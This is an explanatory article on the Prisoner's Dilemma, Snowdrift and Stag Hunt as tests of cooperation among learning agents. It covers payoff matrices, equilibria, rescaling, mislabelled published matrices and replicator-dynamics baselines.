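# Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and Stag Hunt as tests of cooperation in learning agents

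## The three games and what makes cooperation hard in each

The Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift and Stag Hunt are two-player games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players decide at the same time, without conferring, whether to cooperate or defect. In all three games, both players do better when both cooperate than when both defect, but they can easily end up with something worse than mutual cooperation, for a different reason in each game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by defecting whatever the other does. In Snowdrift, one person can do the job alone, and each player would rather the other did it. In Stag Hunt, players want to cooperate, but only if they can count on their partner.

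Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and biologists, economists and philosophers later studied all three games. Computer scientists now use them to test learning agents, which are programs or simulated populations whose behaviour changes with experience. Researchers typically measure how often the agents cooperate, add a mechanism they expect to raise the rate, and measure again. A mechanism that stops agents from exploiting cooperators may not increase cooperation among agents that defect to protect themselves, so success in one game is weak evidence that the mechanism will work in the other two.

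### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The three games are symmetric, meaning that the players could swap roles without changing the game, so four payoffs describe each game completely. Each player gets R ("reward") when both cooperate and P ("punishment") when both defect. When one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T ("temptation") and the cooperator gets S (the "sucker's payoff"). These names suit the Prisoner's Dilemma best, because in Snowdrift the "sucker" does better than he would by defecting too.

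A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. An equilibrium need not be good for either player. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy chooses at random, cooperating with some fixed probability. For a mixed strategy to be part of an equilibrium, both actions must give the player the same average payoff; otherwise the player would always choose the better one.

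Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use four conditions to decide whether such a game is a social dilemma, a situation in which private and common interest pull apart:

- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
- 2R > T + S: two cooperators earn more between them than a defector and a cooperator do.
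- T > R or P > S, or both: there is some reason to defect.

The condition on 2R is the least obvious. Without it, two players who meet repeatedly could take turns exploiting each other and earn more than steady cooperators. The condition also matters in a single round if both players cooperate with the same probability. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* shows that in Snowdrift, which it calls Chicken, a probability of 1 gives them the highest expected payoff as long as 2R is at least T + S. If 2R is smaller, they do better with a probability below 1. Researchers who treat full cooperation as the ideal are therefore relying on this condition.

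Two differences between payoffs carry the reasons for defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence (2022)* measures greed as T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator, and fear as P − S, the loss from cooperating against a defector. These are quantities, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* reserves the two words for them, with no claim about what a player feels. That restriction is useful for programs, which may have no feelings at all. If the partner cooperates with probability x, then switching from cooperation to defection changes a player's expected payoff by

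x × Greed + (1 − x) × Fear.

The best response is to defect when the sum is positive and to cooperate when it is negative. Every equilibrium below follows from this expression.

The example payoffs set R = 1 and P = 0 in all three games, so mutual cooperation is worth one unit more than mutual defection and only T and S vary. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) use the same convention in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*.

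| Game | T | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Snowdrift | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

In the three matrices below, the rows are one player's actions, the columns are the partner's, and each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

### Prisoner's Dilemma: greed and fear together

The mathematician Albert Tucker gave the Prisoner's Dilemma its story. Police hold two members of a gang in separate cells and have only enough evidence to convict them on a minor charge. They offer each prisoner the same deal. If only one testifies, that prisoner goes free and the other serves three years. If both stay silent they serve one year each, and if both testify they serve two. Staying silent means cooperating with the other prisoner. If less prison counts as a higher payoff, the payoffs are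 ordered T > R > P > S.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.4, 1.4 |
| **Defect** | 1.4, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

Defecting yields 1.4 against a cooperator, while cooperating yields 1. Defecting yields 0 against a defector, while cooperating yields −0.4. The gain from defecting is 0.4 in both cases, so the expression above equals 0.4 for every x. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning that it is the best response to whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a payoff of 0 each, although both players would prefer the 1 each from mutual cooperation. There is no mixed equilibrium because the two actions never have equal payoffs.

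*Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004) describes cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as a gift: the giver pays a cost c and the receiver gets a larger benefit b. Setting b = 1.4 and c = 0.4 produces the example payoffs. Defecting saves a player 0.4 whatever the partner does, so in a single round, a player who knew the partner's move in advance would still defect. For the same reason, a promise to cooperate would give the partner no reason to cooperate in return, even if the partner fully believed it.

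### Snowdrift: greed without fear

In Snowdrift, two drivers are stopped on either side of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each can shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car (defect). If both shovel, they share the work and both get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both remain stuck. Mutual defection is therefore the worst outcome for each driver, and the payoff ordering is T > R > S > P, which differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in the order of S and P.

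Snowdrift is also called Chicken or hawk-dove. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worst for both. In hawk-dove, the name biologists use, two animals compete for food or mates, and each either escalates or gives way.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | 0.4, 1.4 |
| **Defect** | 1.4, 0.4 | 0, 0 |

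In the snowdrift story, getting home is worth 1.4. Two drivers who shovel together put in 0.4 of effort each, and a lone shoveller puts in 1.0. Working alone is somewhat wasteful because a lone shoveller and a free rider earn a total of 1.8, while two shovellers earn 2. These payoffs therefore narrowly meet the strict condition 2R > T + S. Hauert instead assumes that the total work is the same however many people do it, which makes T + S equal to 2R. Under his assumption, the pair earns the same total when one driver does everything, and mutual cooperation is only fairer.

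In Snowdrift, the best action depends on the partner. A player gains 0.4 by staying in the car if the partner shovels, and by shovelling if the partner doesn't. In each of the two pure equilibria, one player cooperates and gets 0.4 while the other defects and gets 1.4. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could raise their payoff from 1 to 1.4 by defecting.

The third equilibrium is mixed. The gain from defecting is 0.4x − 0.4(1 − x) = 0.8x − 0.4, which is zero when x = 0.5. If each player cooperates half the time, neither can do better by switching. The four outcomes are then equally likely, so the average payoff is (1 + 0.4 + 1.4 + 0) / 4 = 0.70, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation. Most of the shortfall comes from the quarter of encounters in which both players defect.

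*The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas (2025)* calls Snowdrift a weak dilemma because some cooperation survives at equilibrium. That is fair as a comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a cooperation rate alone can mislead. The rate is 50% both at an equilibrium where one player cooperates and the other defects, and when each player cooperates with 50% probability. The pair earns 1.8 in total in the first case, shared very unequally, and 1.4 in the second, shared equally on average.

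Which equilibrium the players can reach in Snowdrift also depends on whether they can tell themselves apart. In a lopsided equilibrium, one player shovels and the other free rides, but the payoffs don't determine who does which. Two copies of the same program that receive the same observations and choose independently have the same probability of cooperating, so they can reach only the mixed equilibrium. If they observe different roles, such as who arrived first, they can also reach the lopsided equilibria.

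### Stag Hunt: fear without greed

The Stag Hunt story comes from Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which hunters who need one another to take a deer abandon their posts as soon as a hare runs past. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, finds the same structure in two of David Hume's examples. Two men in a rowing boat move forward only if both row, and one who rows alone wastes his effort. Two neighbours can drain a shared meadow only if both do their part. In the game, hunting stag is cooperation and hunting hare is defection, and the payoffs are ordered R > T ≥ P > S.

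T can equal P because a hare hunter's payoff may not depend on what the other player does. In Skyrms's simplest version, a hare is always worth 3, a shared stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone brings 0. He also allows games where a hare hunter does slightly better when the other player hunts stag, because there is then no competition for the hare. The example payoffs follow this pattern but with a larger difference, since a lone hare hunter gets 0.6 and two hare hunters get 0 each.

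| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.4, 0.6 |
| **Defect** | 0.6, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

In Stag Hunt, greed is negative because betraying a cooperator earns 0.6, less than the 1 from cooperating with them. A player may still defect for fear of hunting alone, and defecting is the better response to a defector. Mutual cooperation, at 1 each, and mutual defection, at 0 each, are therefore both equilibria. The gain from defecting is 0.4 − 0.8x, which is the Snowdrift gain with its sign reversed, so it is also zero at x = 0.5.

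This gives a mixed equilibrium at 50% cooperation, with an average payoff of 0.30, but the equilibrium is better thought of as a tipping point. Cooperating is the best response if a player believes the partner will cooperate with a probability above one half, and defecting is the best response below that. Snowdrift also has a mixed equilibrium at 50%, but there a more cooperative partner is a reason to defect, whereas in Stag Hunt it is a reason to cooperate.

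John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave two criteria for deciding which of Stag Hunt's two pure equilibria to expect. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player at least as much as any other equilibrium and some player more. In Stag Hunt that is always mutual cooperation. Risk dominance concerns safety when a player is unsure what the partner will do. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which both players choose the action with the higher average payoff against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. With the payoffs in Skyrms, stag averages 2 and hare 3, so mutual hare hunting is risk dominant although mutual stag hunting is better for both. Hunting stag becomes the best response only when the partner hunts stag with a probability above 75%.

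Harsanyi and Selten argued in 1988 that rational players would settle on the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Harsanyi abandoned that view in 1995 and made risk dominance the criterion. The dispute matters when choosing payoffs because the tipping point affects how hard a Stag Hunt is. The tipping point is Fear / (Fear + R − T), and mutual defection is risk dominant when Fear exceeds R − T. In the example payoffs, Fear and R − T are both 0.4, so cooperating and defecting each average 0.30 against a partner who is equally likely to do either, and neither equilibrium is risk dominant. Lowering S from −0.4 to −0.6 would move the tipping point to 60% and make mutual defection risk dominant.

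Exact ties like this are common in work on learning agents. The Stag Hunt matrices in Leibo and colleagues (R = 4, T = 3, P = 1, S = 0) and in *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (R = 3, T = 1, P = 0, S = −2) both have a tipping point at 50%. Defection is not risk-dominant in either game, so agents that cooperate in them have not overcome a risk-dominant alternative.

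### What repetition does to the Prisoner's Dilemma

Players who meet more than once can base each choice on what happened in earlier rounds. A strategy is then a rule for the whole series of rounds, and the payoffs that matter are totals over the series. Skyrms shows how much this changes with a small example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1. After each round there is a 0.6 chance of another, so a series lasts 2.5 rounds on average. Players can use only Always Defect, which defects in every round, or Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects in every later round.

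Two Trigger players each earn 3 a round, for a total of 7.5. Two Always Defect players each earn 2 a round, for a total of 5. When a Trigger player meets an Always Defect player, the defector earns 4 in the first round and 2 in each later one, for a total of 7, while the Trigger player earns 1 and then 2 a round, for a total of 4. These totals have the Stag Hunt ordering, 7.5 > 7 > 5 > 4. Always Defect no longer dominates, because the best reply to Trigger is now Trigger.

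Repetition makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but still risky. By the tipping-point formula, a player should choose Trigger only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to do so, which leaves mutual defection risk dominant. Skyrms concludes that the prospect of future rounds turns the problem of the Prisoner's Dilemma into that of Stag Hunt without solving it. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* concludes that results about Stag Hunt therefore also bear on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All of this holds only if the chance of another round is high enough, since otherwise the repeated game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

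### The plane of T against S

With R set to 1 and P to 0, a game is defined by T and S alone, and Santos and colleagues plot it as a point on a plane with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical. Greed is a reason to defect where T > 1, and fear is a reason where S < 0. Both apply in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which occupies the lower right of the plane. Snowdrift lies above it and Stag Hunt to its left. Only part of the Snowdrift quadrant, the triangle below the line T + S = 2, meets the condition 2R > T + S. The example game lies just below this line, and Hauert's version lies on it.

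The upper left has neither greed nor fear. Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco (2012) call this the Harmony game, with the ordering R > T > S > P. Cooperation is dominant there, so self-interest alone leads a player to cooperate. Whether Harmony counts as a dilemma depends on the definition. It fails the last of the four conditions in Leibo and colleagues, but *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* includes it in a broader class that requires only that mutual cooperation beat mutual defection, that a defector earn more than the cooperator it meets, and that each player always prefer a cooperative partner.

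The three example games are at three corners of a rectangle, and the fourth corner, T = 0.6 and S = 0.4, is a Harmony game. Lowering T by 0.8 turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Stag Hunt, and raising S by 0.8 turns it into Snowdrift.

Some cooperation mechanisms turn one game into another. If a designer fines a player 0.8 for defecting against a cooperator in the example Prisoner's Dilemma, T falls from 1.4 to 0.6 and the agents are now playing Stag Hunt, where they may still end in mutual defection. If the designer instead fines every defection 0.8, including mutual defection, P also falls, to −0.8. The ordering becomes R > T > S > P, which removes the dilemma. A paper might describe either rule as "a penalty for defecting", even though the two rules produce different games.

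### The agents that researchers test

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. In a single round of one of these games, a policy is just a probability of cooperating. In repeated play it can depend on past rounds, and in richer environments it can depend on everything the agent sees. Learning means changing the policy, and researchers use several methods to produce that change.

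Individuals in a simulated evolving population do not need to learn. Each one has a strategy and collects payoffs from playing its neighbours or random partners. Strategies that earn more spread by reproduction or imitation. Santos and colleagues use populations of about 10,000.

Reinforcement learners are single agents that improve by trial and error. Leibo and colleagues used deep Q-networks, in which a neural network estimates how much long-run reward each available action will bring, given what the agent currently sees. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. Training moves the estimate towards the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the next situation. A discount factor sets the weight of later rewards. At the study's value of 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate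 one. The discount factor has the same mathematical role as the chance of another round in the Trigger example, so a learner with a low discount factor is in effect playing a short game. These learners are also "independent", meaning that each treats the other as part of its surroundings and does not model the other's learning.

The same study extends the dilemma to Gathering, a game with no preset payoff matrix. Two agents collect apples on a grid and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other. No single action is labelled as defection, so the researchers count how often each policy fires and class peaceful policies as cooperative and aggressive ones as defecting. They then pair the policies and calculate R, T, P and S from the average rewards. Whether such a game is a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt depends on this classification, and a different dividing line might produce a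 different matrix.

Language models, which learn from large amounts of text, are the newest subjects. Experimenters usually describe the game and its payoffs in words and ask the model to choose. Some change the model's policy through further training, called fine-tuning. Many others test the model as it is, so it learned anything it knows about cooperation before the game began, possibly from texts about these same games.

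## Choosing payoffs that make the games comparable

If agents cooperate less in one game than in another, the cause may be the type of game or just the particular payoffs chosen. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested an agent that builds a statistical model of its partner and plans eight rounds ahead. One partner, "two tit for tat", cooperates only after the agent has cooperated twice in a row. The agent learned to cooperate with this partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Stag Hunt. This seems odd because the Prisoner's Dilemma gives players two reasons to defect and Stag Hunt gives them only one.

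Poland and Hutter attribute the agent's failure to cooperate in their Stag Hunt to the relatively high payoff for defecting, which gives it little reason to explore. Their matrices support this. To get its partner to cooperate, the agent must first cooperate against a defector for two rounds, losing P − S each time. The total loss is 2 in their Prisoner's Dilemma and 4 in their Stag Hunt, while the later gain, R − P, is 2 a round in both. When the agent planned nine rounds ahead instead of eight, it cooperated in Stag Hunt too.

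The choice of payoffs can also put a mixed equilibrium almost anywhere. In the example Snowdrift game, lowering T from 1.4 to 1.1 raises cooperation at the mixed equilibrium from 50% to 80%, while lowering S from 0.4 to 0.1 instead reduces it to 20%. In the example Stag Hunt, raising T from 0.6 to 0.9 moves the tipping point from 50% to 80%, while raising S from −0.4 to −0.1 instead moves it to 20%. A researcher could therefore find more cooperation in Snowdrift than in Stag Hunt, or the reverse, depending on the matrices chosen.

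### Rescaling a matrix

To put a matrix on the common scale, subtract P from every payoff and divide the results by R − P. This sets R to 1 and P to 0, and the other two payoffs become

T′ = (T − P) / (R − P) and S′ = (S − P) / (R − P).

Neither step changes any best response, so the equilibria stay the same. A common Prisoner's Dilemma has T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, or 5-3-1-0 for short. After rescaling, it has T = 2 and S = −0.5, so greed is 1 and fear is 0.5.

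Wang, Kokubo and colleagues (2015), in *Universal scaling for the dilemma strength in evolutionary games*, proposed two measures of how strong a dilemma is. Ito and Tanimoto (2018), in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes*, give the formulas:

- Gamble-intending dilemma strength: D′g = (T − R) / (R − P)
- Risk-averting dilemma strength: D′r = (P − S) / (R − P)

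These are greed and fear, rescaled by dividing by R − P. The rescaling doesn't change the equilibria of a single round, but it matters once a cooperation mechanism is added. Suppose players can use only Trigger or Always Defect, and each round has a probability w of leading to another. Ito and Tanimoto's payoffs for this case give a rescaled greed of (1 − w)D′g − w in the repeated game. The repeated game becomes a Stag Hunt when this is negative, which happens when w exceeds D′g / (1 + D′g).

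The Prisoner's Dilemmas 4-3-1-0 and 4-3-2-0 both have T − R = 1, but D′g is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The first therefore becomes a Stag Hunt when w exceeds one third, and the second only when w exceeds one half. Players lose less by falling back to mutual defection in the second game, so the threat of it deters them less.

Wang and colleagues considered five mechanisms: repeated meetings, reputation, kinship, competition between groups, and fixed networks of neighbours. They proved that in an infinite population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the two strengths alone determine which strategies are stable and where any mixed equilibrium lies. They report a similar result for the chance that one strategy takes over a finite population. Mobilia (2015), in *Re-parametrizing the dilemmas*, considers the finite case the real advance, because simpler rescalings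 already handled infinite populations. He leaves open whether the measures extend to asymmetric games or to games with more strategies. In simulations, the measures worked well on all but highly heterogeneous networks, so two games with equal strengths may still have different outcomes on those networks.

### Payoffs that the agents actually see

Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change the equilibria, but it can change how a real agent behaves. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five commercial language models on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at ten payoff scales and in five languages. Changing only the scale substantially altered how much the models cooperated, often in opposite directions for different models. Simple reinforcement learners can also be sensitive to scale. The learners in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* change their policies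 in proportion to the gradient of expected payoff, so multiplying every payoff by ten makes each update ten times larger unless the researcher reduces the step size to match.

Setting P to 0 creates a different problem by turning some payoffs into losses. *Loss avoidance during social interactions* models people who have an extra aversion to any loss, however small, and shifts all the payoffs in a game by a constant to separate this motive from others. With the example payoffs, a lone cooperator gets −0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, while Snowdrift contains no losses. An agent that avoids losses would therefore have a reason to treat the games differently that is unrelated to their equilibria.

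It is therefore safer to use the rescaled matrix for analysis and show the agents positive numbers, with the same R and P in every game. Multiplying the example payoffs by 5 and then adding 5 gives whole numbers:

| Game | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 12 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Snowdrift | 12 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

### Published matrices on the common scale

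The table below rescales some published payoff matrices. The "canonical", "medium", "harsh" and "mild" Prisoner's Dilemmas come from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which tests language models on 38 games. Poland and Hutter use the 4-3-1-0 version, as does *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026).

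| Game | Original T, R, P, S | T | S | Greed | Fear | T + S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "canonical" | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "medium" | 6, 3, 1, 0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "harsh" | 7, 3, 1, 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, "mild" | 4, 3, 2, 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 4-3-1-0 | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
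| Stag Hunt, Poland and Hutter | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stag Hunt, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* | 3, 4, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chicken, Poland and Hutter | 4, 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| "Easy Chicken", Poland and Hutter | 4, 3, 0, 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1.67 |

The "mild" game is presumably so named because its T − R is half that of the canonical game, but its R − P is also half as large. After rescaling, the two games have the same greed, and the mild one has four times the fear. Cooperating less in the mild game would therefore not be a sign that a model is irrational.

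Using the same four payoffs in each game doesn't make the games comparable either. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* illustrates all three with 4, 3, 1 and 0, but R − P is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 3 in Chicken and Stag Hunt. Rescaled greed and fear are therefore 0.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma but only 1/3 in magnitude in the other two. For its experiments, the thesis uses a better method, fixing R at 3 and P at 1 and choosing greed and fear directly.

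### Checking that a matrix matches its name

A matrix can also be mislabeled. Checking the label starts with reversing the signs if the numbers are penalties, so that higher is better. Cooperation is then the action that both players would prefer they both take. The signs of greed and fear determine whether the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, Snowdrift, Stag Hunt or Harmony.

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studies communication between language models in all four games. Its printed Snowdrift matrix gives each player 3 if both choose the first action and 1 if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the player who picks the first action gets 0 and the other gets 5. If these numbers are payoffs, the matrix is the 5-3-1-0 Prisoner's Dilemma. A lone cooperator gets 0, which is less than the 1 from mutual defection, but in Snowdrift a lone cooperator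 must get more than mutual defection gives.

Reading the paper's numbers as penalties, as it describes some of them, still gives a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second action becomes cooperation, and each player receives a penalty of 1 for mutual cooperation and 3 for mutual defection, while a lone cooperator receives a penalty of 5 and a lone defector receives none. This is the paper's own Prisoner's Dilemma matrix with the two actions swapped.

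The Stag Hunt matrix has the right ordering if the numbers are payoffs, but the text states that they are penalties, which makes it a Snowdrift game. Either way, the four printed matrices contain only three different games, with Snowdrift missing if the numbers are payoffs and Stag Hunt missing if they are penalties.

This may be only a printing error. When Buscemi and colleagues told the models to send each other numbers in the Snowdrift condition, the models most often sent 3, 0, 5 and 1. This suggests that the models saw these four values, but it doesn't show which outcome each value belonged to. The same values would make a Snowdrift game if a lone cooperator got 1 and mutual defectors got 0. Without the exact prompts, a reader cannot tell whether the results labelled Snowdrift came from a Snowdrift game.

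### When taking turns beats mutual cooperation

The payoffs in Poland and Hutter's Chicken are in the right order for that game, but they break the condition 2R > T + S. In their story, two coauthors each want the other to write the paper. If only one writes, the writer gets 1 and the other gets 4. If both write, each gets only 2, because Poland and Hutter assume that the two work badly together. Coauthors who take turns writing alone therefore average (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 a round, more than the 2 they would get by always cooperating.

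This makes the cooperation rate, already ambiguous in Snowdrift, even less reliable as a measure of success. Two agents that take turns cooperate 50% of the time and average 2.5 each per round. Two that always cooperate earn 2, and two that each cooperate at random half the time average only 1.75. The best and worst of these three pairs therefore have the same cooperation rate. Even in a single round, where agents can't take turns, two agents that cooperate with the same probability do best when that probability is about 83%, earning 2.08 each on average.

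The "harsh" Prisoner's Dilemma also has this problem. Players who take turns exploiting each other earn an average of 3.5 a round, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. In the "medium" version, the two patterns earn the same. A language model that alternated in the harsh game would be scored as only partly cooperative, even though it was following the best joint plan.

One remedy is to choose payoffs that satisfy the condition, as Poland and Hutter do in "Easy Chicken" by raising R from 2 to 3. Otherwise, researchers should measure welfare and look for turn-taking directly. *Self-concept in fairness and rule establishment during a competitive game* measures turn-taking between people playing Chicken by counting the pairs of consecutive rounds in which they swap roles. Perfect turn-takers swap in every pair, while two players choosing at random with equal odds swap in one pair out of eight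 on average. The study treated a count as too high to be chance if it reached the level of the top 5% of a million simulated games with random parameters.

### What to hold equal

A researcher might want to match the three games on the size of greed and fear, the position of the mixed equilibrium, or the gain from cooperation, but cannot match them on all of these at once.

Matching the size of greed and fear restricts the choice of matrix. On the common scale, a Snowdrift game meets the turn-taking condition only if greed and S add up to less than 1. Greed is already 1 in the canonical Prisoner's Dilemma, so no Snowdrift game that meets the condition can match it. The 4-3-1-0 version narrowly fails because its match would have T = 1.5 and S = 0.5, which makes taking turns earn exactly as much as mutual cooperation. The example payoffs use 0.4 to avoid this. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*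 faces the same limit in its experiments. Greed is 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and −1 in Stag Hunt, but it has to be below 1 in Chicken, where the thesis sets it to 0.5.

Making greed and fear equal in size also sets the mixed equilibrium at 50% in both Snowdrift and Stag Hunt. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no mixed equilibrium. A researcher who wants a harder Stag Hunt, with a tipping point at 75%, must make fear three times as large as R − T. If fear stays at 0.4, T must rise to about 0.87.

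The gain from cooperation is even harder to match across the games. R − P is 1 in every rescaled game, but it measures the gain over mutual defection, and self-interested players don't always defect. In the example Prisoner's Dilemma they both defect, so full cooperation would raise the average payoff by 1. In Snowdrift it would raise the average by only 0.30, because players already average 0.70 at the mixed equilibrium. In Stag Hunt the gain is 1 if players are stuck in mutual defection and zero if they already cooperate. Multiplying the Snowdrift payoffs by 3⅓ would raise its gain to 1, but would also raise its greed from 0.4 to 1.33.

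When studying a mechanism that changes incentives, it makes sense to match greed and fear across the games, because the same fine or subsidy then has the same amount to overcome in each. The tipping point matters more when studying whether learners can escape mutual defection. In either case, researchers can allow for unequal gains by reporting the share of the available gain that a mechanism captured. For example, raising the average payoff by 0.15 captures half of the gain available at Snowdrift's mixed equilibrium but only 15% of the gain available in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

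Games can differ in their stories as well as their payoffs, which matters for agents that read a description. *A single 'weight-lifting' game covers all kinds of games* offers a way to keep the story constant. Players choose whether to help lift a weight. Each helper pays a cost, the chance of success depends on how many help, and success benefits both players equally. Suppose the benefit is 2, the cost is 1, two helpers always succeed and the lift always fails if nobody helps. If a lone helper succeeds 70% of the time, the expected payoffs equal those of the example Snowdrift. If a lone helper succeeds 30% of the time, they equal those of the example Stag Hunt. The example Prisoner's Dilemma needs a benefit of 2.8, a cost of 1.8 and a 50% chance of success for a lone helper.

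### Sampling a grid of games

Even if the three matrices are well matched, each is only one point in its game's region of the plane of T against S, and a mechanism that works at that point may fail elsewhere in the same game. Sampling the plane is safer. Ito and Tanimoto analyse games with both dilemma strengths between −1 and 1, which corresponds to T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1.

A practical grid within that range varies T from 0.2 to 1.8 and S from −0.8 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2. It leaves out T = 1 and S = 0, where greed or fear is zero and the game lies on a border. This gives 64 games, 16 in each quadrant, and includes all three example games. Of the 16 Snowdrift games, six meet the turn-taking condition, four lie exactly on the line and six break it, so their cooperation rates need separate treatment. The Harmony games serve as a control, because an agent that fails to cooperate there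 has failed to learn its own best action.

Results are best shown on a map of the plane, since an average over a quadrant depends on where the researcher stopped sampling. A map can also separate the effects of greed and fear. *Evolving cognitive environment drives critical transitions in voluntary vaccination dynamics* did this with a model in which people either get vaccinated or rely on others to do so. Outcomes in the Prisoner's Dilemma closely resembled those in Chicken, and outcomes in Stag Hunt resembled those in Harmony, so greed mattered much more than fear. This was partly because roughly 40–60% of the population were successful free riders, whose payoff depends on greed, while only 5–15% were vaccinated people who still became infected, whose payoff depends on fear. A single Prisoner's Dilemma matrix could not have separated these effects, because it contains both reasons to defect.

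## What self-interested learners do in each game

Before testing a mechanism, a researcher needs to know how often the same agents cooperate without it. This baseline depends on the game, the learning rule, its settings and the length of training. If agents cooperate 50% of the time with a mechanism, it has probably changed their behaviour a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where simple learners tend towards defection, but it may have had no effect in Snowdrift, where many learners settle at 50% without it.

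### One large population

The simplest baseline is a very large population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If a share x of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The advantage of cooperating is the difference between them:

x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)

The gain from cooperating is the gain from defecting with its sign reversed. With the example payoffs, it equals −0.4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 0.4 − 0.8x in Snowdrift and 0.8x − 0.4 in Stag Hunt.

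The replicator equation turns the advantage into a prediction. As Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe it, each strategy grows in proportion to its payoff relative to the population average. That average is x times the cooperators' payoff plus (1 − x) times the defectors' payoff, so cooperators exceed it by (1 − x) times the advantage. The share of cooperators therefore changes at the rate

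dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (advantage of cooperating).

The factor x(1 − x) is positive unless everyone already does the same thing, so the sign of the advantage determines the direction of change. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the advantage is always negative and cooperation dies out. A population that starts at 50% cooperation falls to about 2% after ten units of time. In Snowdrift the advantage is positive below 50% and negative above it, so the population settles at 50%. In Stag Hunt the signs are reversed, so a population that starts above 50% ends in full cooperation and one that starts below 50% ends in full defection.

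Stag Hunt therefore has no single baseline rate of cooperation, because the outcome depends on the share of agents that cooperate at the start. If the tipping point is 50% and starting shares are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, half the populations end in full cooperation and half in full defection. The mean is 50%, although no population ends there. A mechanism that lowered the tipping point to 30% would raise the mean to 70%, but a population that started at 20% would still end in defection. Reporting how many runs end in cooperation for each starting share is more informative than reporting the mean.

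### Two separate learners

Many experiments use just two agents, each with its own policy. Let x now be the first learner's probability of cooperating and y the second's. Each learner responds to the other's probability, so one equation becomes two. In Snowdrift they are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.4 − 0.8y) and dy/dt = y(1 − y)(0.4 − 0.8x).

Suppose the first learner starts by cooperating 40% of the time and the second 60%. The first learner's advantage from cooperating is −0.08 because its partner cooperates fairly often, so it cooperates less. The second learner's advantage is +0.08 because its partner cooperates less often, so it cooperates more. The gap widens until the first learner always defects and the second always cooperates.

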